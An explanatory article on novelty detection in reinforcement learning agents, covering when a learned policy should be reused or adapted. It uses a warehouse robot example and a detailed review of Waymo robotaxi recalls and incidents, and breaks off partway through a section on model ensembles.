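# Novelty detection and the reuse of learned policies: when an agent should treat a situation as familiar and when it should adapt

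## What does a novelty gate decide?

Novelty detection is the task of recognising that present experience differs from the experience a system learned from. It matters for agents, meaning programs or robots that act as well as observe, because behaviour that worked before may now be wrong. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, point out that in situations far from training, learned behaviour tends to become unpredictable without any sign of uncertainty. A novelty gate is the part of an agent that compares current experience with past experience and determines whether the agent reuses what it has learned or does something else.

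Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to carry crates across dry concrete from a loading dock to a delivery point, and does this well. Later, someone hangs new posters on the wall, a pipe leaks onto the floor, and the manager moves the delivery point to another aisle. Each of these events is new to the robot, and each calls for a different reaction.

### The task and the policy

The robot learned by reinforcement learning (RL), a method in which an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward, a number that scores each step. Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple:

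M = ⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩

S is the set of states; for the robot, a state is its position, speed, heading and load. A is the set of actions, here wheel torque and steering. The dynamics p(s′ | s, a) give the probability of the next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward r(s, a) might be 1 for a delivered crate, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

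A policy is a rule, usually a learned one, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In symbols, π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of rewards from the present step onwards:

G<sub>t</sub> = R<sub>t+1</sub> + γR<sub>t+2</sub> + γ²R<sub>t+3</sub> + …

The robot receives only camera images and wheel readings, so it can't observe the state directly. For such cases, Khetarpal and colleagues add a function x(o | s), the probability of observation o in state s. They use "task" to mean one MDP whose parts stay fixed over time.

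As the robot follows its policy in the training warehouse, it produces a stream of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The training distribution describes how often each kind of transition occurs. Experience from that distribution is in-distribution, and experience from a different one is out-of-distribution (OOD). These terms are defined by the training data, which may not match the conditions the designers planned for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this difference with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. Chinese signs are outside the conditions its designers planned for, but even a rare European sign, which is within them, may never be learned if it appears in only a few training images.

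### Posters, a wet floor and a moved delivery point

New posters alter x(o | s), the link between the state and what the camera records, but not p or r. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, call such a change a sensory anomaly. Hodge and colleagues give the example of an agent that trained by day and works by night. The old route is still the best one, so the posters are what Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, calls a nuisance novelty, a change that leaves the best solution as it was. The robot may still not follow that route, because a policy that steers by camera images may react to a poster, and a poster that covers a navigation marker removes information the robot needs.

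The wet floor looks almost the same as the dry one, but p(s′ | s, a) is different. Stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ the coefficient of friction and g gravity. If the water halves μ from 0.6 to 0.3, a robot travelling at 2 metres per second needs 0.68 metres to stop instead of 0.34. If its policy learned to brake half a metre from a rack, the robot stops in time on dry concrete but hits the rack on wet concrete, even though the camera images are nearly identical until it brakes. Nasvytis and colleagues call this kind of change, which alters the dynamics, a semantic anomaly.

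The wet floor can be described as a new environment or as the same environment with a hidden property that has changed value. Khetarpal and colleagues treat these descriptions as complementary. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) uses the second in a similar example, where a robot's velocity depends on load, floor friction and wheel torque, and friction is hidden and varies along the way. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses a related formalism, the contextual MDP, in which a parameter c, such as a friction coefficient, specifies one MDP with its own dynamics and reward. The hidden-property view is practical for a gate because it treats wetness as a variable, so the floor can dry and the old policy can become right again.

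Moving the delivery point changes only r. The robot can still drive, brake and turn, but it no longer earns a reward for taking crates to the old location. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "task generalisation" for changes of reward alone, as here, and "dynamics generalisation" for changes of dynamics alone, as with the wet floor. A monitor that checks camera images or predicts the next state will not detect the change on the way to the old delivery point. Only the missing reward or a new instruction reveals it. This holds if the delivery point is a coordinate on a map. If workers carry a physical rack to another aisle, the images and obstacles change too, so Balloch classes a moved goal as a change to objects.

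The starting conditions can also change. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the context parameter controls the distribution of starting states as well. For example, the robot might start at a different dock and cross aisles it never crossed in training. Its experience would then be unfamiliar even though the dynamics and reward are unchanged.

Researchers disagree about which of these changes count as OOD. Haider and colleagues reserve the term for semantic changes, which shift the dynamics, and treat sensor noise as a separate and better understood problem. Nasvytis and colleagues include both sensory and semantic anomalies in "generalised" OOD detection. The broader usage suits a gate better because the robot has to react sensibly to both posters and water, even if that means driving on when it sees posters.

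### Score, threshold and response

A novelty gate has three parts: a novelty score, a threshold τ above which the gate raises an alarm, and a response. The score is a number that grows as current experience looks less like training experience. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for such detectors, requires one score per time step: z<sub>0</sub>, z<sub>1</sub>, z<sub>2</sub>, ….

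Haider and colleagues run the trained policy in its familiar environment, record the transitions and split them in two. They use the larger part to fit a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. They then measure the model's prediction errors on the rest, the calibration data, and use those errors to set the threshold τ. When the agent is deployed, the model predicts the outcome of each action, and the detector compares this prediction with what happens after the agent acts. The prediction error is the novelty score. The detector treats a transition as familiar if its score is below τ and as OOD otherwise.

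Suppose the robot chooses an action ten times a second and its speed predictions on dry concrete are never off by more than 0.05 metres per second, so τ is set to 0.05. When it brakes from 2 metres per second on the wet floor, the model predicts a speed of 1.4 after a tenth of a second, but the actual speed is 1.7. The error of 0.3 is six times the threshold, so the alarm goes off the first time the robot brakes hard.

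The response can take several forms:

- The robot keeps its current policy, as it should with the posters.
- It switches to another policy from its policy library, a store of policies learned on earlier tasks. This is possible if it once learned to drive on a wet floor elsewhere.
- It adapts the current policy or learns a new one.
- It stops or asks for help. Nasvytis and colleagues mention a self-driving car that parks at the roadside, and Mittag and colleagues a return to a safe controller.

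One score and one threshold give only a yes or a no, which isn't enough to choose among these. The posters and the wet floor could both push a score over τ but call for opposite reactions. Balloch therefore separates three tasks: detecting a change, characterising it (working out what has changed), and adapting to it. Haider and colleagues concede that their detector doesn't determine how to react and still needs a fallback, such as a human operator.

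An agent can also adapt without a gate. Balloch observes that adaptation requires neither explicit detection nor characterisation of novelty, since an agent that never stops learning will adjust to a wet floor without classifying it as new. But training only on data from the changed environment can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the agent loses abilities it had before. A robot that spends a week learning on wet concrete may drive badly once the floor dries. A gate offers some protection because it gives the agent a reason to leave a good policy unchanged.

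### Two ways to be wrong

A gate can fail by missing a change or by raising an alarm without need.

| | The gate treats the situation as familiar | The gate treats the situation as new |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, as in training | Correct reuse: the robot delivers as usual | False novelty: the robot halts, asks or relearns without need |
| Wet floor, which the old policy does not fit | False familiarity: the robot brakes too late | Correct alarm: the robot slows down, switches policy or calls someone |

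False familiarity is a missed detection and false novelty is a false alarm, and the two are seldom equally harmful. The posters fit neither row because they are new, but the old policy may still work well. Mittag and colleagues label every step after they introduce a disturbance as anomalous, so an alarm at the posters would count as a success. Haider and colleagues expect no alarm when a disturbance is so slight that the policy performs as before. Under that rule, the same alarm would be a mistake if the robot ignores the posters. A published detection rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

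Four measurements recur in the literature, including the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of novel cases that trigger an alarm. If a robot makes 100 trips over a wet floor and the gate raises an alarm on 90 of them, the rate is 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of familiar cases that trigger an alarm, so 20 alarms in 1,000 dry trips is a rate of 2%. The effect of a false-positive rate depends on whether it is measured per trip or per step. A rate of 2% per trip means one needless halt in fifty trips on average, while 2% per step, at ten steps a second, means a false alarm every five seconds on average.

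Raising the threshold lowers both the true-positive and false-positive rates, so neither means much alone. Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to require a false-positive rate of X% at a true-positive rate of Y%, rather than vaguely asking for a robust detector. Mittag and colleagues report the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous steps.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes how well a score separates novel from familiar cases across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a random novel case scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three wet trips score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three dry trips score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the wet trip scores higher in eight of the nine wet–dry pairs, and the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold may exist, but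 the gate may still be using a poor one.

Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of a change and the alarm. If the robot reaches the water at step 400 and the alarm comes at step 415, the delay is 15 steps, or a second and a half. At full speed, the robot covers three metres in that time. Mittag and colleagues enter the last step of the run as the alarm time when a detector never fires, so their mean delay mixes slow alarms with missed ones. A detector that fires all the time has almost no delay but is useless, so delay is meaningful only alongside the false-positive rate.

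### Why the problem differs from spotting odd images

Much of this vocabulary comes from image classification, where *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes a shift in how inputs look from a shift in their categories. A picture of a zebra, for example, fits neither category of a program that sorts cats from dogs. Driving has no such categories. Haider and colleagues note that many different policies can be equally good for the same observation, so there is no list of correct answers that a new situation could fall outside.

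An agent's actions also affect what it observes next, which Mittag and colleagues stress as a difference between policies and classifiers. A robot that skids on the wet floor ends up at odd angles close to the racks, so its camera images become unfamiliar too, although the water itself was nearly invisible. To test detectors on a simulated lunar lander, Mittag and colleagues could add sensor noise to recorded flights, but they had to run new flights with a stuck engine control because that fault changes where the lander goes.

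An agent's actions can also keep it from seeing evidence of a change. Balloch built a grid world in which lava at first ends the episode with a penalty and later becomes safe to cross. The lava looks the same after the change, so the agent can find out only by stepping on it, which a well-trained agent has learned never to do. In his experiments, some learning algorithms never discovered the shortcut across the lava. Similarly, if the warehouse robot always drives through the leaking aisle at walking pace, it never brakes hard enough there to reveal the lost grip.

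Time also confounds the measurements. Some scores drift upwards during an episode even when nothing has changed. If the disturbance always begins partway through, such a score gets a good AUROC without detecting anything, because it is higher on late steps than on early ones. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare each disturbed step with the same step of an undisturbed run. One of their eight detectors looked strong on the raw measure but fell close to chance in this matched comparison.

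Finally, the evidence arrives gradually. Dust on a camera lens, an example from Nasvytis and colleagues, causes systematic errors in a series of readings, each of which may look harmless by itself. They propose accumulating scores over many steps instead of judging each step alone. On a floor that is merely damp, the robot's speed predictions might be off by 0.04 metres per second each time, always in the same direction but below the threshold of 0.05. Twenty such errors in a row are hard to attribute to chance, but at full speed the robot drives four metres in those twenty steps.

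## What does each kind of mistake cost?

When the gate misses the wet floor, the robot brakes too late and hits the rack at about 1 metre per second. The policy itself doesn't prevent this, because its action probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input, so it always produces some action. It may give "hold speed" a probability of 0.98 because that was right at the same spot in training, when the concrete was dry, so the 0.98 carries no information about the water. Since no alarm goes off, nobody comes to look, and the robot makes the same mistake on its next trip.

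### Reusing a policy that does not fit

Reuse can also slow down learning. Suppose two robots both know how to drive, and the manager has moved the delivery point to one of four aisles. The first robot has no preferred aisle, so it reaches the new point once in four trips on average. The second has learned the old route so well that it enters the new aisle once in 1,000 trips. Until it does, it earns nothing that would draw it there. The missing reward at the old aisle will gradually weaken its habit, so the wait may be much shorter than 1,000 trips, but its experience is still a handicap. This is negative transfer, which one can write as a difference:

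transfer = J<sub>reuse</sub> − J<sub>fresh</sub>

Here J<sub>reuse</sub> is the return the agent reaches after a given amount of training when it starts from old knowledge, and J<sub>fresh</sub> is the return it reaches after the same amount of training without that knowledge. Transfer is negative when J<sub>fresh</sub> is larger. A poor result alone doesn't prove negative transfer. For example, the old policy brakes too late on a wet floor, but an untrained robot couldn't steer around the rack at all, so the old policy may still be the better place to start.

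If the agent keeps learning while it works, false familiarity can also damage the policy it stores. Suppose the robot's policy library has an entry for wet floors that starts braking 0.9 metres from the rack. The floor dries, but the gate still classifies it as wet, so the robot keeps updating the wet-floor entry. On dry concrete 0.5 metres is enough, and each trip moves the stored distance a tenth of the way towards that value. After ten trips it is 0.64 metres. The robot has had no accidents and has become faster, so nothing seems wrong. The next time the pipe leaks, the gate correctly picks the wet-floor entry, but the robot needs 0.68 metres to stop on a wet floor and hits the rack at about half a metre per second. This kind of damage is hard to trace because the gate made its mistake days before the crash.

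### Alarms without need

The most obvious harm from false novelty is lost time. A robot that halts in an aisle also delays the robots behind it. The harm is greater if the robot responds to the alarm by learning a new policy through trial and error, because it makes mistakes while learning. If it needs 500 practice trips and one in 25 ends in a collision, it will have 20 collisions while relearning a task it could already do.

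False alarms can fill a policy library with copies. If the robot raises a false alarm on 2% of dry trips and saves a new policy each time, 1,000 trips on the same dry floor could add 20 policies. Each copy learns only from the trips the robot assigns to it, so the robot ends up with many poorly practised policies for one floor. If it chooses among them by trying each for one trip, choosing takes 20 more trips.

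A false alarm can also lead an agent with only one policy to retrain it and overwrite behaviour the agent still needs. If the false alarm comes on a quiet Sunday, when no forklifts are about, the robot retrains on that day's trips and by Monday may no longer give way to forklifts. The gate would then have caused the catastrophic forgetting it should help to avoid.

False alarms also change how people respond to the gate. Suppose 1% of trips cross a wet floor, and the gate catches 90% of those but also raises a false alarm on 2% of dry trips. In 10,000 trips, it raises 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones. A worker who checks every alarm finds a dry floor more than two times out of three, and may start to clear alarms without looking. The robot then drives across wet floors even when the gate has detected the water, so too much false novelty causes the same harm as false familiarity.

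### Cars that drove on

Driverless taxis provide the largest public record of both kinds of behaviour. Other road users can see what they do, and US law requires manufacturers to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even defects they have already fixed. Most of the record concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The companies don't publish how their cars decide whether a situation is familiar, and the software may not contain a separate novelty score. An incident therefore shows what the car did but not why. Outsiders depend largely on Waymo's own explanations of the causes in its recall filings.

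In some of those explanations, the car failed to recognise what was in front of it. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 cars that sometimes failed to detect thin barriers. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports at least seven low-speed crashes into objects such as chains and gates between 2022 and 2024, none with injuries. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones on six occasions. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs. These cases come closest to false familiarity in the strict sense of a missed detection.

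The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away. If Waymo's account is right, detection worked here but the response failed, so a more sensitive detector would not have saved the car. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim measure, used weather limits and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. NHTSA replied that the company still had to describe a final remedy.

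Waymo gives a similar explanation for cars that passed stopped school buses. Its software includes a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how this rule went wrong in 3,067 cars. A car would stop or begin to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. The software would then determine that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would move off to clear the way. The rule was older, but this behaviour appeared only with an August 2025 software release, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The rule therefore became harmful because another part of the system changed, even though the street stayed the same.

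In November 2025, NHTSA wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented and asked whether the company had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after the date Waymo said it had deployed the fix (*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

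A car can also recognise a situation but stop responding to it too soon. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo stopped at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. After they passed, the car drove on without a signal from him and collided with another vehicle. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese account of the recall filing, Waymo attributed the error to its software not retaining the officer's command while he was out of sight. A gate that judges each moment separately could make the same mistake, because the evidence that a situation is unusual may disappear before the situation ends.

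### Closed lanes and the freeway ban

The freeway cases led to the strongest action by a regulator. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the recall filing, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The first would be a failure of detection and the second a failure of response. Waymo halted freeway driving, updated the software of 3,871 cars and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

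The problem came back in the autumn. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. In one case, on 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but the newspaper reports three more entries on the 9th.

The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past a traffic break. In this manoeuvre, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all lanes so that nobody can overtake, usually to protect people who are clearing the road ahead. Hogan had never heard of it before he moved to California, and it confused him the first time, but he slowed down anyway because a police car was swerving with its lights on. The Waymo briefly moved onto the hard shoulder to get by, according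 to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. The highway patrol confirmed, in Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, that several officers used their vehicles to hold it back, after which it stayed behind them.

Hogan's experience illustrates why unfamiliarity need not be dangerous if the response is cautious. He did not know what a traffic break was, but he did not need to know that to slow down.

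On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into active construction zones. Waymo also stopped its commercial freeway rides in its other markets. *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News) reports that, to get the ban lifted, the company must show that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them. Requiring both is sensible, given how many of the recalls were for failures to respond correctly. On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, one for closed lanes and one for hand-directed traffic. It had finished the update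 for the second but was still working on a remedy for the first.

Even the facts of an incident can be in dispute. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* described a car that drove through police tape into a closed crash scene on 20 November. Waymo told the station that an officer had strung the tape while the car was stopped, and that the car inched forward only after the tape had come loose and fallen. The car missed an obvious warning only if the first account is right.

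### Cars that stopped

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars had a policy of treating dark junctions as four-way stops, and Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm their choice before moving. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed the answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small.

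One cause made many cars unsure at the same time, which is a problem even though each request looks harmless on its own. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once a day at random moments, 70 people are on duty, and each answer takes a minute. A request then arrives about every two minutes, and the staff are nearly idle. If all 800 cars ask within the same five minutes, the staff can answer 350 of them in that time. The other 450 are left waiting, perhaps in the middle of a junction, and the last of them waits more than six minutes longer.

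The real figures are of a similar size. Waymo said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., though not necessarily all at once. At a hearing in March 2026, the company said that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. CBS News also reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, which Waymo's blog post does not mention. The two explanations are compatible, since a request goes unanswered whether it can't get through or is at the end of a long queue. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure", because Waymo could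 not help so many cars at once, and thought it should have suspended service earlier.

How many cars stalled is uncertain. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that Waymo's lawyer refused to give regulators a number, calling it a "trade secret". SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That is nearly twice the number of cars in Waymo's filing, so it may count some cars more than once. SFCTA also lists at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand, and at least three in which a Waymo hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes Waymo's representative as describing a "small number of instances" of obstruction. Three may be a small number, but the count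 doesn't measure the harm, which can be serious even if only one ambulance is delayed.

Only part of the blackout was a case of false novelty. Dark junctions were familiar, so a car that requested confirmation and then did what it had already planned did not need to ask. But police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, and a request there may have been worthwhile. A blackout across a third of the city was also new to the fleet, even if each dark junction was not. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing them could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent.

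People outside Waymo bore most of the consequences. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of San Francisco's emergency management department, testified that police and fire crews were becoming "default roadside assistance" for Waymo's cars. In Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*, she also recalls that one of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold with the company. The same article describes a Waymo in Austin that froze across a street, blocking an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The ambulance had to reverse and take another route. After Waymo cars added to gridlock on 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for stricter rules for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

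Flooding has also stopped Waymo's cars. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) relays a local blog's report from November 2026, when the water reached three feet in places. A stopped car blocks the lane whether it was right to stop for three feet of water or wrong to stop for a puddle. After the blackout, Waymo began to give its cars more information about regional power cuts so they would cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively. After the San Antonio flood, it kept them off roads that might be under water. The first change makes the cars less hesitant and the second makes them more cautious, which suggests that no single setting suits both problems.

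### Crash rates

The available comparisons suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, and none of the evidence above shows the opposite. Waymo's own figures, reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), are 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, but that doesn't show how the rate compares with that of human drivers. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 crashes of autonomous vehicles that California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November. Because that count isn't adjusted for the miles each company drove, it mostly reflects the size of Waymo's fleet.

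A self-driving car can have a good average safety record and still behave poorly in rare situations. If one mile in 10,000 is unusual and the car is 50 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere, its overall crash rate rises by only about half a per cent. Crash statistics also leave out other harms, such as delays to ambulances. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation, which similarly concluded that the cars may reduce many of the risks that human drivers pose, but that they create others, such as disruption to emergency crews.

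### Whether a safe stop exists

If a needless halt in the warehouse wastes five minutes, and a collision damages a rack and closes an aisle for eight hours, one collision causes as much delay as 96 halts. A designer would accept many false alarms to prevent one collision, and can set the threshold accordingly. This calculation assumes the robot can safely stand still while it waits for help.

Many agents can't stop safely. A lander that halts its engines halfway down will crash, so false novelty may do as much harm there as false familiarity. On a freeway, a car that stops in a live lane risks being hit from behind, and one that carries on may hit a road crew. Slowing down reduces both risks, and Waymo's summer update made its cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone. But the car in the flood also slowed down, and that was not enough.

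The harm a stop does can also change within a day. One car that waits for a minute at a dark junction is a nuisance, but dozens at once can keep fire engines out of a district. The harm also depends largely on where the car stops. CBS News reports that most of the Waymo cars that lost contact during the blackout pulled over and parked. These cars left the road open, while those that stopped in junctions had to wait there for a remote worker, a police officer or a tow truck.

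## What can an agent measure to tell whether a situation is familiar?

Of the candidate novelty scores, the spread of the policy's own action probabilities takes the least computation, because it needs no extra model. But the spread can be small even in an unfamiliar situation, as when the robot on the wet floor gave "hold speed" a probability of 0.98. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) compared this spread with a surprise score from a separate predictive model and found only a weak relation at every stage of training. A gate therefore needs a measure of familiarity that is separate from the policy's action probabilities.

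### Distance from the training mean

Suppose an engineer records the robot's speed and load at every step of training. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new reading x lies from the training mean μ, and it takes into account how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training data, and z is, strictly, the square of the distance. In training, the robot drove slowly with heavy crates and fast when it was nearly empty, so speed and load have a correlation of, say, −0.8. If its speed is now one standard deviation above average and its load is one below, z is 1.1. If both are one standard deviation above average, z is 10, because the robot rarely drove fast with a heavy load, even though each value is ordinary by itself.

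If the training data follow a Gaussian distribution with p features, familiar scores follow a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, so the engineer can choose a false-positive rate and look up the threshold. With two features, for example, 1% of familiar steps score above 9.2. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to the last hidden layer of a policy network, from which the network computes its action probabilities. They fit one Gaussian to the layer's values for each action, and the score is the distance to the nearest Gaussian. They tested the method on Atari video games, using images from other games as the OOD cases, which is a much less subtle change than water on a floor.

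The threshold is only as reliable as the assumption that the data are Gaussian. If a robot spends most of its time at the dock and the delivery point, its average position is halfway along the aisle, so the score is lowest at a place where it never stops. The training data may also be contaminated. If the pipe leaked for a day while the engineer was collecting data, that day's skids inflate Σ, and later skids score lower. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a robust version, which computes μ and Σ from the most tightly packed subset of the data. With contaminated data, it performed as well as the ordinary version or much better.

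Estimating Σ is hard when the input has thousands of features, so some designers compress the input first. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) does this for a simulated particle accelerator, where a learned policy sets the strength of 22 magnets. A neural network compresses the 16,000 numbers describing the beam's shape into three. When the distance computed from those three numbers exceeds the threshold, a slower search method that needs no model of the accelerator takes over from the policy. As one magnet drifted by up to a metre, the distance rose from about 2–4 to about 5–6. These ranges are close together, and the paper leaves the threshold as a value to calibrate.

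Like the wet floor, the moving magnet changes the dynamics, but a score on observations alone detects it because the observation covers the whole beam, including the stretch that the magnet distorts. The robot's camera gives no comparable view of friction.

### Density

A density estimate copes better with a robot that has two usual places. Kernel density estimation puts a small bump K, of width h, on each of the n training points and adds the bumps up:

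p̂(x) = (1 / nh<sup>d</sup>) Σ<sub>i</sub> K((x − x<sub>i</sub>) / h)

Here d is the number of features, and the novelty score is −log p̂(x). The estimated density peaks at the dock and at the delivery point, and is near zero in an aisle the robot never entered. But the method needs far more data as features are added. With each feature divided into ten intervals, two features give 100 cells to fill with examples, and eight features give 100 million.

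Low density also doesn't always mean that a situation is new. Haider and colleagues found this in simulated tasks where a robot moves quickly from its starting position to a stable one and stays there. The start is only a small part of each episode, so density-based methods rated it as more unusual than the disturbance they were meant to detect, and several did worse than chance. A warehouse robot's gate with the same weakness would raise an alarm whenever the robot left the dock.

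High density can also mislead. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) describes neural networks trained to estimate the density of images, using photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses. The networks assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the new images are "simpler" than the training set. If someone hung a white sheet across the aisle, the robot's gate might give it a higher familiarity score than the aisle itself.

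Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest why an unfamiliar input can have a high likelihood. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 100 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 10 units away, so a point at the centre has the highest likelihood even though it is unlike the data. They therefore test whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, and count a likelihood that is too high as evidence of novelty too. This test detected novel inputs in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed.

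### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder f compresses an input into a few numbers, and the decoder g tries to restore the input from them. After training on familiar data only, the pair should restore familiar inputs well and others badly, so the score is the error of the copy:

z = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

The posters raise this score sharply. The decoder has learned to draw bare walls, so it blurs a poster or leaves it out, and the error is large. The wet floor looks almost like the dry one, so the copy is good and the score stays low. Pixel error depends on how much of the picture has changed, which may have little to do with how the change affects driving.

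Mittag and colleagues stress that a powerful autoencoder may also reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well. Even a visible, dangerous change may not raise the reconstruction error enough to be detected. When Zollicoffer and colleagues added lava to a grid world, the errors before and after the change overlapped so much that no threshold separated them.

### Why the states alone don't reveal the water

Just before it brakes, the robot is travelling at 2 metres per second in its usual aisle. A tenth of a second later it is travelling at 1.7 metres per second. Both states are familiar, the second because the robot passes through that speed whenever it stops. But in training, a tenth of a second of full braking from 2 metres per second slowed it to 1.4, never 1.7. A score computed from one state at a time gives no sign of a problem until the robot is much too close to the rack.

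Any of the scores above can take the whole transition as input instead of only the state. Haider and colleagues tried this with a score that measures distance to the nearest training examples. Adding the action and the next state raised its AUROC from 0.49 to 0.65 under severe disturbances in a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart. They point out that a robust policy corrects small errors and so keeps the system among familiar states. This makes the disturbance harder to detect.

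The choice of sensor also matters. If the robot calculates its speed from wheel rotation, and the wheels lock on the water, the reading falls to zero while the robot keeps sliding. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) reports a similar fault on a real robot arm. The experimenters shifted the base joint by 10 degrees, and the joint readings did not show the shift. A predictive model that used two cameras still detected the fault.

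### Disagreement among models

An ensemble is a group of models that learn the same job from slightly different samples of the data. Suppose M models each predict the next state from the current state and action, ŝ<sup>(m)</sup> being the prediction of model m and s̄ the average. Their disagreement is the variance:

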